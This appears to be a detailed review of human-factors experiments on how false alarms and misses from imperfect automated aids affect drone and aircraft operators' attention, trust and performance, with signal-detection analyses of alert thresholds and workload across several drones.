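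Dixon and Wickens fitted a computational model to the 2004 data, which suggested that compliance fell in proportion to the alarm's false-alarm rate, that reliance rose in proportion to its hit rate, and that the two were largely independent. Within about two years they were less sure, and Dixon and colleagues described the same line of experiments as showing that misses affected only reliance, while false alarms appeared to affect both. They attribute the weak evidence to the measures of the concurrent task, which were too insensitive to settle the matter with so few participants.

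Based on this work and an early version of the Wickens and Dixon synthesis, McCarley and Wickens thought an aid could still support performance if its reliability was above about 80 percent, although they added that this threshold was "far from an absolute value". The figure that later became famous was 70 percent. The two experiments tested alarms only at 60, 67, 80 and 100 percent reliability, so they could show at best that the break-even point for this job lay somewhere between 67 and 80 percent.

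### Following the pilots' eyes

The Illinois group had previously inferred where pilots were attending from how well they did each task. But a pilot who reported a failure late might have ignored the alarm, or might have looked at the gauge at once and taken a long time to decide. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) ran the mission again and recorded pilots' eye movements in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*.

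Thirty-nine student pilots volunteered. Each flew one practice leg and nine experimental legs in one of four conditions: no alarm, a perfect alarm, a 60 percent reliable alarm prone to false alarms, or a 60 percent reliable alarm prone to misses. Ten failures occurred during the session, some during ordinary flight and others while the pilot was inspecting a target. Each failure lasted 30 seconds. If the pilot hadn't reported it by then, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded.

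The false-alarm-prone version made three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone version made three misses and one false alarm. The 60 percent figure comes from counting four errors against ten failures, which leaves out the long stretches when the alarm was correctly silent. If all ten failures were real, the false-alarm-prone version gave nine true alerts and three false ones, so 75 percent of its alerts were true. If the ten events included the false alarms, the share was about 67 percent. Either share is much higher than that of many alarms people use at work.

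Wickens and colleagues told pilots in advance whether their alarm was "perfectly reliable" or "not perfectly reliable", and which kind of mistake an imperfect alarm would tend to make. Pilots encountered only three false alarms in nine legs, so some of the differences between the groups may come from these instructions rather than from experience with the alarm.

The alarm made no real difference to the main job. Pilots steered equally well, reported equally well on command targets and asked for their instructions about equally often in all conditions, although the last of these had varied in 2004. The other two jobs did change:

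| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 60%, false-alarm-prone | 60%, miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of opportunity found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Time to report a target | 6.1 s | 6.5 s | 7.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Failures detected, quiet periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to report a failure, quiet periods | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
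| Time to report a failure, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

In quiet periods, even the bad alarms helped pilots monitor the gauges. Pilots caught every failure without an alarm, but all three alarms cut the time they took by more than half. In busy periods, pilots did worse with either of the 60 percent alarms than with no alarm. Those with the false-alarm-prone version reported fewer than half of the failures, although it had sounded for nearly all of them, while pilots with no alarm reported 92 percent.

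The statistical evidence is fairly strong for the gauges but much weaker for the target search. On the gauges, workload and alarm type interacted for both accuracy and response time (p < 0.01). In busy periods, operators responded more slowly (p < 0.01) and less accurately (p = 0.04) with the false-alarm-prone alarm than with the miss-prone one. In the search task, the share of targets found ranged from 61 to 89 percent, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), and search times did not differ significantly.

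### Where attention went

During quiet flight, Wickens and colleagues measured the percentage of time that pilots spent looking at each window:

| Window | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 60%, false-alarm-prone | 60%, miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view (search) | 50.0 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 45.5 |
| Map (navigation) | 36.7 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| Gauges | 13.0 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| Message box | 4.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 11.9 |

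The perfect alarm let pilots cut their time on the gauges by more than half. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm, and spent less time on the camera view, where the camouflaged targets appeared. The two 60 percent alarms differed by 10.9 percentage points in time on the camera view, or about 65 seconds in every ten minutes of quiet flight. Time on the map didn't differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that pilots kept up their navigation and took the extra time for the gauges from the target search.

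These percentages are approximate. Shares of one person's looking time can't total more than 100%, but the columns add up to between 104% and 111%, so a difference of a few points means little.

For busy periods, the researchers measured how long pilots took to look at the gauges after an alert, or after the failure itself if they had no alarm:

| No alarm | Perfect alarm | 60%, false-alarm-prone | 60%, miss-prone |
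|---|---|---|---|
| 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked as quickly as those with the perfect one, as Meyer's prediction implies. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone version took about 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots with no alarm. The differences across the four groups were statistically significant (p = 0.004).

Wickens and colleagues also tried to split the delay into parts. In busy periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm took about 19 seconds longer to report a failure than pilots with the perfect one, but only 11.5 seconds longer to look at the gauges. The researchers attribute the remaining 7.5 seconds to pilots checking the gauges to confirm the alert before responding. That is plausible, but the subtraction only works if both averages cover the same failures, and they probably don't. Pilots without an alarm took an average of 19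 seconds to first look at the gauges after a failure, but an average of 11.5 seconds to report it. Nobody can report a failure on a gauge before looking at it, so the two averages must come from different sets of events, or one of them is wrong.

### How an error reaches a task the alarm never touched

The fault alarm didn't mark anything in the camera view, so in principle a pilot could have searched for targets equally well whatever mistakes it made. But its mistakes could still affect the search, because a pilot can look at only one window at a time.

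With an alarm that tends to miss failures, the pilot keeps glancing at the gauges while it is silent, and each glance takes a little time away from watching the terrain. A failure stays on a gauge for 30 seconds, so the pilot can notice it late and still report it, but a truck under a tree may leave the picture during a glance. The quiet periods in the eye-tracking study suggest that the alarm's misses can therefore make the pilot overlook a target, even if the pilot reports every failure.

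An alarm prone to false alarms does its harm at a different time, when the pilot is busy. For example, the pilot may be circling a building and have zoomed in to count weapons when the alarm sounds. Some earlier alarms were false, and looking away would mean losing the place in the image, so the pilot finishes the inspection first and may never check the gauge. The false alarms therefore harm the task that the alarm was supposed to support. In quiet periods, the same pilot has little to interrupt and responds within three seconds.

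One finding doesn't fit this division. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm spent twice as much time on the gauges as those with the perfect alarm, and about as much as those with no alarm. In Meyer's scheme, false alarms should not affect reliance, so these pilots should have trusted the alarm when it was silent. Wickens and colleagues suspect that the false alarms made pilots distrust the system in general. A simpler possible explanation is that the alarm did miss one failure and pilots knew it was imperfect, so it was reasonable to check the gauges now and then. Separating the two explanations would require an alarm that gives false alarms but never misses a failure, like the one Dixon and colleagues later tested with a continuous tracking task.

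The eye-tracking data show that the alarm's mistakes changed where pilots looked, but it's less clear that looking at the camera view for longer helped them find more targets. Pilots with the perfect alarm spent 58.7 percent of their time on the camera view, compared with 50 percent for pilots with no alarm, but found slightly fewer targets (82 percent versus 89). The perfect alarm in the 2003 experiment hadn't improved the search either. Finding a camouflaged target may depend as much on how hard the pilot concentrates as on where the pilot looks, or the groups may have been too small for the averages to be reliable.

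The small size of the groups is a serious problem for the whole study. Judging from the test statistics, only about 30 of the 39 volunteers were included in most of the analysis, which leaves seven or eight pilots in each condition. With eight people per group, a standard two-sided test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only when it is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions. The test would usually miss a moderate effect on the search. Each pilot also met only ten failures. If half of those fell in busy periods, one more missed failure would change that pilot's score for those periods by 20 percentage points.

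Several of the reported p-values are also one-sided, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction. The difference between the two 60 percent alarms in time spent on the camera view, for instance, has a reported p of 0.06, or about 0.11 in a two-sided test. For time spent on the gauges, p rises from 0.03 to about 0.06. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers used Meyer's theory to predict the direction before they started. By the stricter two-sided tests, though, the shift of attention away from the search under the miss-prone alarm is a trend in the predicted direction that a larger study would need to confirm. The evidence for slow responses to the false-alarm-prone alarm is stronger.

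### Giving the unreliable aid to the harder job

In all of these experiments, the alarm supported the easiest of the pilot's three jobs. The gauges had marked danger zones and took little thought to read, and pilots without an alarm caught every failure in quiet periods. An alarm that is right 60 percent of the time can add almost nothing to that except speed.

Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested an unreliable aid for finding targets instead of an unreliable fault alarm. The aid searched the camera view for military targets alongside the pilot, a very difficult job. According to Dixon and colleagues, who describe what appears to be the same experiment, the gauges had a perfectly reliable alarm. The researchers also told participants whether to give priority to the search or the concurrent task, whereas pilots in the earlier experiments had mostly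 worked this out for themselves.

This time an aid with a reliability of 0.6 improved performance. That is below every published estimate of the crossover point that the Illinois group was using, and an aid with the same nominal reliability had badly hurt performance on the gauges. This is probably because people gain more from a mediocre aid on tasks they do badly alone. Pilots had caught nearly every gauge failure without help, but a camouflaged vehicle is easy to overlook.

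The type of error mattered here too, but Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance explained only part of what happened when Wickens, Dixon and Johnson moved the aid's alert threshold. The instructions about priority made more difference with a miss-prone aid, probably in part because such an aid leaves more of the searching to the person, so the person's effort matters more. With a false-alarm-prone aid, directing people's attention to the aided task made the combined performance of person and aid worse.

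Dixon and colleagues report that false alarms also disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did. In the gauge experiments, the miss-prone alarm had seemed to disrupt the pilot's other work more. The effort of checking may explain the difference. A pilot can check a false alarm on a gauge with one glance at a coloured zone. To check a false target in the original simulator, the pilot had to circle it and zoom in, because the zoom worked only while the drone was circling. If the variant kept that feature, the pilot had to circle every false target and neglected everything else on the screen until the check was over.

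## Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Drone pilots in the Illinois simulator responded slowly to an alarm that was often false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, which is also the title of Breznitz's 1983 book on the subject. The effect harms performance on the task that the alarm supports. Dixon and colleagues suspected that false alarms also harm the operator's other work, which would make them worse overall than misses. Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok later summarised the research on alerts in the same way.

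The drone experiments were too small and insensitive to settle the question, so Dixon and colleagues ran a simpler one, published in *Human Factors* in 2007. Each imperfect aid made 32 errors, either all false alarms or all misses, and the researchers measured performance on the concurrent task continuously.

### An aid that never misses and an aid that never gives a false alarm

Thirty-two students did two tasks at once on one screen. At the top, they used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in the centre of a box. At the bottom, they monitored a single gauge designed to be hard to read, with a bar around the rim showing thousands and a needle showing hundreds. Two numbers above the gauge gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation. If these were 5,500 and 800, readings from 4,700 to 6,300 were safe. Participants pressed a key when the reading left the safe range.

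Each trial lasted 30 seconds and began with a new ideal value and range. Participants did 20 practice trials and then 80 test trials, and the gauge failed in half of the test trials. Failures and false alarms began between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial. The aid's alert was a synthetic voice saying "one". At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show participants whether they had been right.

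Eight students worked without an aid and eight had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 percent:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Trials with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 72 |
| Miss-prone aid | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 8 |

Only 40 of the false-alarm-prone aid's 72 alerts (56 percent) were true. Half of all trials contained a failure, so an alert gave the participant little information. But there was never a failure when this aid stayed silent. The miss-prone aid's alerts were always true, but its silence was correct only 56 percent of the time. Participants knew in advance which way their aid tended to err.

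The results on the gauge were:

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with a correct alert | – | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with a correct silence | – | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
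| Agreement with a wrong alert | – | – | 0.35 | – |
| Agreement with a wrong silence | – | – | – | 0.05 |

People with the false-alarm-prone aid were less accurate and slower than people with no aid, and both differences were statistically significant. The miss-prone aid did not significantly change either measure. False alarms therefore did more harm than misses on the task that the aid supported.

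The agreement rates show that nearly all of the lost accuracy came from false alarms that people believed. People with the miss-prone aid caught 95 percent of the failures it missed, but people with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 35 percent of its false alarms, or about 11 of the 32. They still reported 93 percent of real failures, almost as many as people with the perfect aid, but they also reported a failure on about 30 percent of the healthy trials. Those two rates give a d′ of about 2.0, close to the reported 2.04.

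This cry-wolf effect is milder than the name suggests. Participants still heeded the voice, but they took more than a second longer to act on a true alert than people with the perfect aid did. Dixon and colleagues attribute the delay to double-checking the gauge. Whatever checking participants did, they still failed to catch a third of the false alarms.

### Worse tracking while the aid was silent

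Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only from the start of each trial until a failure or a false alarm began. During this period, participants should depend on the aid's silence. The false-alarm-prone aid was silent only when the reading was in range, so people using it had no need to look at the gauge until the voice spoke. If reliance depended only on how trustworthy the silence was, they should have tracked as well as people with the perfect aid.

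Operators with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked much worse than those with the perfect aid, with an average error of 243 compared with around 100. The gap was also significant in a separate analysis of the trials in which no failure occurred and the aid gave no alerts. This is the main evidence against the idea that false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. The miss-prone aid also led to worse tracking (182), as Meyer's account predicts. The difference between 243 and 182 was not significant, so the experiment shows that false alarms harmed the concurrent task at least as much as misses did, but not that they harmed it more.

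The 2006 report probably swaps the mean errors of the other two groups. Dixon and colleagues write that the perfect aid "may have improved performance over Baseline", but they give its mean error as 131 and the baseline's as 98, and a higher error is worse. The report's other statistical tests support this explanation. They imply that a baseline of 98 would give a t value of at least 3.6 for the difference between no aid and the average of the two imperfect aids, while a baseline of 131 would give a value between about 2.6 and 3.5. The reported value is 2.55. The argument about reliance holds either way, since 243 is far above both means.

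### Why a false alarm might disturb reliance

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that the aid's voice interrupts operators. The false-alarm-prone aid spoke on 72 trials and the miss-prone aid on only 8, and a sudden voice draws attention involuntarily. Dixon and colleagues suggest testing this by giving each group the same number of attention-grabbing events. But they measured tracking before the voice spoke in each trial, so the disturbance would have to carry over from earlier trials or come from waiting for the next alert.

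Another possibility is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who hears a false alarm can check it at once, but may never discover that the aid missed something. False alarms might then persuade people that the aid is unreliable in general, not just when it raises an alarm. That could well happen in a cockpit, but it fits this experiment less well, because participants caught 95 percent of the aid's misses and the coloured flash told them about the rest.

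The remaining explanation is that people looked at the gauge early to be ready for the alert. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because people with the false-alarm-prone aid took more time to decide, not less. However, the experiment gave participants good reason to prepare. Every trial brought two new numbers, and an alert followed within 12 seconds in nine trials out of ten. Someone who worked out the safe range in advance would track worse even if they trusted the aid's silence. Even people with no aid reported failures in 0.82 seconds on average, which is very quick for a gauge that takes arithmetic to read, so they had probably worked out the limits before the needle crossed them. Repeating the experiment with a range that never changed would remove most of the reason to prepare.

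Participants may also have been unsure that they could trust the aid's silence. They could know that it tended toward false alarms without knowing that it never missed a failure. The practice trials contained about ten failures, and an aid that missed a quarter of all failures would still have a roughly 6 percent chance of catching all ten. Some checking was reasonable at first, though less so by the end of the session.

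### One kind of trust or two

If false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, the two may depend on a single level of trust. Dixon and colleagues warn that their results can't rule this out. Suppose each miss lowers an operator's trust a little and each false alarm lowers it a lot. Suppose also that a small loss of trust is enough to make operators glance at the gauge, but only a large loss makes them slow to answer an alert. Misses would then affect only reliance and false alarms would affect both, as Dixon and colleagues found.

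To show that a single level of trust can't explain both compliance and reliance, a researcher has to find two aids such that people comply more with one and rely more on the other. If a single level of trust explained both, people should comply more with, and rely more on, whichever aid they trust more. State-trace analysis looks for such reversals by plotting one measure against the other. The tracking and response-time data show no reversal, because the false-alarm-prone aid was worse on both.

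People agreed with more of the miss-prone aid's correct alerts (a rate of 1.00 versus 0.93) and with more of the false-alarm-prone aid's correct silences (0.92 versus 0.82), and both differences were significant. Explaining this pattern does not require two kinds of trust. Anyone who becomes generally readier to report a failure, which is sensible with an aid that misses most failures, will agree with more true alerts and fewer correct silences.

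Stephen Rice applied state-trace analysis to this question in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009). In a related study, *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009), Rice and Hunt had people decide whether each image in a series contained an enemy target, a job similar to a drone operator's. An aid gave a recommendation before each image. Rice and Hunt varied the aid's reliability and the type of error it made, compared the results with four theories, and concluded that only a theory with more than one process fitted.

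Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry depends on using aids that make only one kind of error, as those of Dixon and colleagues did. They gave 60 students two seconds to find the digit 3 in a blurred grid of numbers. Before each image, a red signal indicated a threat or a green signal indicated no threat. For half of the students, 90 percent of the red signals were correct, and the green ones were correct either 75 or 95 percent of the time. For the other half, 90 percent of the green signals were correct, and the red ones were correct either 75 or 95 percent of the time.

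Less trustworthy green signals did not affect people's compliance with red ones. But when 75 percent of red signals were correct instead of 95 percent, people stopped relying on the green signals, even though 90 percent of those were still correct. Both changes lowered the aid's overall reliability from about 92 to 81 percent. If people's trust had been a single level that followed overall reliability, compliance would have changed as well as reliance.

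This result also counts against the idea that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Students saw a signal before every image and learned after each one whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. If so, any evidence that the aid is unreliable would make them stop depending on its all-clear, since trusting it can lead to a miss.

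The asymmetry didn't appear in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, by Chancey and colleagues. On balance, compliance and reliance seem to be different responses, but reliance is more easily disrupted, and designers can't assume that false alarms won't affect it.

### Pilots who did better with more false alarms

The cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe suggest the opposite. Besides tracking, pilots had to click on any aircraft that would come within three miles of their own, and a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. Twelve student pilots used the alert with the neutral threshold, and another twelve used the one with the lower threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss.

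Pilots with the lower alert threshold told conflicts from safe passes better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Their tracking error was also lower, at 244.7 compared with 273.7. The cry-wolf effect was small. Response times didn't differ overall, but the lower threshold slowed pilots by about a second when the tracking was easy and when the alert had an intermediate warning level. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are right to prefer false alarms to misses, at least up to a ratio of four to one.

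The evidence for the gain in tracking is weaker than the reported p = 0.05 suggests, because a standard two-sided test on two groups of 12 gives about 0.09 for the same statistic. The gain in d′ is far too large to be chance, but Wickens and Colcombe admit that they can't fully explain it. The alerts were about equally sensitive (1.33 and 1.54), so by the formula for ideally combining a person's judgement with an aid's, the pilots' own sensitivity would have had to be about 1.3 in one group and 3.0 in the other. An alert threshold shouldn't change pilots' own judgement that much. The groups were also in separate experiments with different pilots, so some other difference between them may have contributed. Neither experiment had a group without an alert, so we can't tell whether either version was better than no alert.

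*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006), a doctoral dissertation, reports the same two experiments and two more. Tracking error went down when false alarms went up, although Colcombe writes the opposite in the abstract. Colcombe also writes there that aids with more false alarms led to less accurate working memory, but both memory experiments used only the alert with the lower threshold, so there was no alert with fewer false alarms to compare it with. In the conclusion, Colcombe favours the lower threshold, as Wickens and Colcombe do.

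In the dissertation, pilots with the neutral threshold were 1.3 seconds faster to spot a conflict that the simple on-off alert had missed, which fits Meyer's account. But eye-tracking showed no difference in where pilots looked. In both experiments they spent a little over half of their time looking at the tracking task and just over a quarter looking at the traffic display. If tracking improved because fewer misses freed pilots to attend to it, their gaze should have shifted too. Colcombe suggests that the benefit came from general mental capacity instead, which the experiment didn't measure.

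The memory experiments show that the harm an alert does depends on the task it interrupts. Pilots had to calculate the difference between two headings, two altitudes and two airspeeds, and remember all three answers until it was time to say them. When they heard the numbers, they detected conflicts less well (d′ of 2.55) than when the concurrent task was tracking (3.37). When they saw the numbers on a screen, d′ was 3.72, but they took 4.9 seconds to respond to an alert early in the calculations and 11.2 seconds to respond to one near the end, apparently because they finished the calculations first. An experimenter who looked only at response times might mistake this delay for the cry-wolf effect.

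### Why the experiments disagree

The aids in the two sets of experiments look very different, since one pair was 60 percent reliable and the other 75 percent. But working out d′ and the criterion c for each of them shows that they were about equally good detectors with different thresholds. (A perfect rate has no finite z value, so the calculation counts half an error where an aid made none, as Dixon and colleagues did for their participants.)

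| Aid | Reliability | d′ | c | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, miss-prone | 60% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, neutral | 75% | 1.3 | −0.1 | 78% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, false-alarm-prone | 75% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 69% |
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm-prone | 60% | 1.4 | −1.5 | 56% |

The third row uses the counts in Colcombe's dissertation (36 hits, 4 misses, 16 false alarms and 24 correct rejections). The article's table has 42 hits and 18 correct rejections, but the dissertation's counts match the sensitivity of 1.54 and the 70 percent share of alerts that were true, as Wickens and Colcombe report.

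Dixon and colleagues compared an extremely low alert threshold with an extremely high one. Wickens and Colcombe compared a neutral threshold with a moderately low one, and neither of their alerts was really miss-prone. A moderately low threshold could be better than a neutral one even if an extremely low one is worse than an extremely high one. The table also complicates the 70 percent rule, because the aids that did so badly in the gauge experiment would have been about 76 percent reliable with the same sensors and a neutral threshold.

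Events were present about half of the time in both laboratories, so base rates don't explain the disagreement. They do limit how well either result applies to real operations, where events are usually rarer. Wickens and Colcombe caution that the small cry-wolf effect they found could be larger there.

The effort of checking differed more. A pilot could compare an aircraft's path with a three-mile ring on the display. The students had to read a bar, a needle and two new numbers, then do a sum, while the ball drifted away. Doing that 32 times unnecessarily takes a lot of time and attention, even if people never lose trust in the aid.

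Delay also had different effects in the two experiments. In the gauge experiment, any delay counted against the participant. In the traffic task, waiting could help, because it becomes easier to judge whether two aircraft will come too close as they approach each other. Wickens and Colcombe think this partly explains why the pilots who had more false alarms were more accurate. Waiting would not help with a fault that damages an engine in the meantime.

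Neither experiment gave misses realistic consequences. Participants saw a red flash whether they overlooked a failure or reported one that wasn't there. In driving, where misses have worse consequences, Colcombe describes a simulator study by John Lee and colleagues in which early collision warnings reduced distracted drivers' collisions by 80 percent compared with no warning. Late warnings helped much less. Early warnings are more likely to be false because the situation has more time to change, so this result supports accepting false alarms. But Lee and colleagues measured only how drivers responded to the danger, so they could not detect any harm to other parts of driving, such as lane keeping.

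### Where to set the threshold

Signal detection theory gives a rule for the best threshold if the costs are known. The aid should alert when the evidence is at least β times as likely under a fault as under normal conditions, where

β = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and the corresponding criterion is c = ln β / d′. Rare faults raise the threshold and costly misses lower it. The table below applies the rule to the four-drone operator's fault aid, with its d′ of 2.12, over 1,000 judgements.

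| Base rate | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 492 | 8 | 255 | 66% |
| 10% | 10 times | 87 | 13 | 141 | 38% |
| 1% | 10 times | 5 | 5 | 16 | 24% |
| 1% | 100 times | 9 | 1 | 144 | 6% |

The bottom row shows the situation that designers of collision and engine alarms usually face. The event is rare and missing it could be a disaster, so the best threshold for the aid alone makes 94 percent of the alerts false.

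The rule assumes that each false alarm costs the same and that the operator acts on every alert. The cry-wolf effect breaks both assumptions. The share of faults that the operator catches because of an alert is roughly

share caught = hit rate of the aid × share of true alerts that the operator acts on

With the threshold in the bottom row, the aid detects 86 percent of the faults. If its false alarms lead the operator to act on only half of the true alerts, the operator catches 43 percent of the faults through the aid. With the higher threshold in the row above, the aid detects only 49 percent, but an operator who acted on all of those alerts would catch all 49 percent, with 16 false alarms instead of 144. The best threshold for an operator and an aid together can therefore be much higher than the best threshold for the aid alone. Similarly, in a theoretical analysis by Sorkin and Woods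 (1985), cited by Wickens and Colcombe, a person and an aid did better together than the person alone only if the aid's false-alarm rate was fairly low.

How much higher depends on how quickly operators stop responding, and the experiments differ widely on this. The pilots with the traffic alert were delayed by about a second at worst. The busy drone pilots with a false-alarm-prone alarm reported fewer than half the failures. Colcombe also describes an experiment by Bustamante, Anderson and Bliss that found the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. People with a difficult tracking task responded faster to a monitoring alarm with a low or medium threshold but got no benefit from one with a high threshold.

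Designers can also change when the alert sounds. Colcombe points out that a collision alert could be almost perfectly accurate if it sounded only at the last moment, but the pilot would then have no time to turn. An earlier alert gives the pilot time but is less reliable, because winds shift and other pilots change course. Warning early enough therefore causes some false alarms, and raising the threshold to remove them would also remove some of the warnings that leave time to act.

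## From one drone to two and four

An alert threshold that suits an operator with one drone may be too low for an operator with four, because each extra drone adds alerts and errors but the operator has no more time to handle them. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how fast the load grows, and a few experiments have varied the number of drones to see how this affects the operator.

### Alerts per hour

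The fault aid from the worked example gives 27 alerts per 100 judgements, 18 of them false. Suppose each drone requires 20 judgements an hour, and the operator needs 45 seconds per alert to find the right screen, read the gauge, decide what to do and return to the video.

| Drones | Alerts per hour | True | False | Faults missed per hour | Minutes per hour spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
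| 1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 10 | 54 | 18 | 36 | 2 | 40 |

The alarm is a minor nuisance with one drone, but with ten, checking alerts takes 40 minutes of every hour, 27 of them spent on healthy gauges. Checking would fill the whole hour at just under 15 drones. An aid that made no errors would give only the 10 true alerts per 100 judgements, and checking would then fill the same operator's hour at 40 drones.

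Engineers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from an equation that uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs some:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

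In the example, each drone gives an alert every 667 seconds on average. The check takes 45 of those seconds, so the neglect time is 622 seconds. The equation gives 622 / 45 + 1 = 14.8 drones, the same limit as before.

Nobody could really supervise that many. The operator would have no time left for the search, and alerts would pile up long before the hour was full. If alerts arrive at random and the operator deals with them one at a time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator gets to an alert:

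average wait = (b × t) / (2 × (1 − b))

Here t is the time per check and b is the share of the hour spent checking. With one drone, b is 0.07 and the average wait is under 2 seconds. The average wait is about 8 seconds with four drones and about 47 seconds with ten. Ten drones produce ten times as many alerts as one, but the average wait is nearly thirty times as long. b is also the chance that a new alert sounds while the operator is still checking an earlier one, which is 27 percent with four drones and 68 percent with ten. For this reason, Cummings and Mitchell extend the fan-out equation to include the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator.

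Raising the alert threshold gives the operator fewer alerts to check. The stricter version of the same aid, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, gives about 7 alerts per 100 judgements. An operator with four drones would then spend about 4 minutes an hour on checks instead of 16, but the aid would miss nearly 4 faults an hour instead of 0.8. For any number of drones, the lower threshold adds about four minutes of checking for each extra fault it catches. Those four minutes matter much more to someone with ten drones than to someone with one, so the best threshold probably rises as the fleet grows.

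Several assumptions behind these figures are doubtful. The 45 seconds matters as much as the number of drones, because a three-second glance at a gauge would cut the four-drone operator's checking to about one minute an hour. The table also assumes that the operator checks every alert, but an operator who has started to ignore alarms will spend less time on them and miss more faults. Two faults per drone per hour is also far more than any real aircraft should have. If only one judgement in 100 concerned a real fault, four drones would still produce about 17 alerts an hour, and on average fewer than one of them would be true.

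### When drones make the same mistake

The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of drones. Suppose each of four drones makes one judgement, each judgement has a 90 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. For ten drones it is about 35 percent. For all four to be right 90 percent of the time, each judgement would need to be about 97 percent reliable.

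The most important assumption here is that the aids err independently, and it may well be false. Four drones from one manufacturer may run the same software. If low sun makes a hay bale look like a truck to one drone, it may do the same to the others, and a gust that trips one vibration alarm could trip all four. The table below compares independent errors with two other cases. In the middle column, a shared condition makes all four aids right or wrong together in half of the rounds, and they err independently in the rest. In the last column, they are always right or wrong together.

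| Four aids, each 90% reliable | Independent errors | Shared half of the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four right | 66% | 78% | 90% |
| All four wrong | 0.01% | 5% | 10% |
| Average number wrong per round | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average number of errors is the same in every column, so the hourly totals in the earlier table hold whether or not the drones share software. When they do, the operator has longer quiet periods followed by several errors at once, rather than frequent, brief interruptions from one error at a time. If four alarms sound together and each check takes 45 seconds, the fourth drone waits two and a quarter minutes. That is much longer than the 30 seconds a failure lasted in the Illinois simulator before the screen flashed red.

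Shared errors also make agreement between drones less informative. Suppose a target aid has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the fault aid, 90 and 20 percent, and one object in ten is really a truck. When one drone marks an object, the chance that it is a truck is 33 percent. If a second drone with independent errors marks the same object, the chance rises to 69 percent. If the second drone always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 33 percent, and an operator who takes the second mark as confirmation would be badly misled.

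### What a second drone costs when the aids work

Another drone makes the operator's job harder even when the automation makes no errors. The Illinois group measured this effect by adding a second drone to the three-job mission it had already used with one. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes the experiment in full, and the same researchers published it in *Human Factors* in 2005 as *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The 2003 report gives the number of pilots as 24 in its abstract but 36 in its methods section. The statistical tests fit 36, with 12 in each of three conditions.

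In Wickens, Dixon and Chang's study, every pilot flew one mission with one drone and another with two. Each drone had its own 19-inch monitor, joystick, keypad, targets and gauges. One group of pilots had no aids. A second group heard flight instructions and an alarm for system failures, instead of having to read the message box and watch the gauges. The third had an autopilot that flew straight to each destination once the pilot typed in the coordinates. The aids always worked.

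| | No aid, 1 drone | No aid, 2 drones | Sound, 1 drone | Sound, 2 drones | Autopilot, 1 drone | Autopilot, 2 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of opportunity found | 57% | 40% | 45% | 28% | 92% | 79% |
| Failures detected | 85% | 73% | 92% | 98% | 93% | 83% |
| Time to detect a failure | 7.2 s | 10.9 s | 3.6 s | 3.9 s | 8.3 s | 11.2 s |
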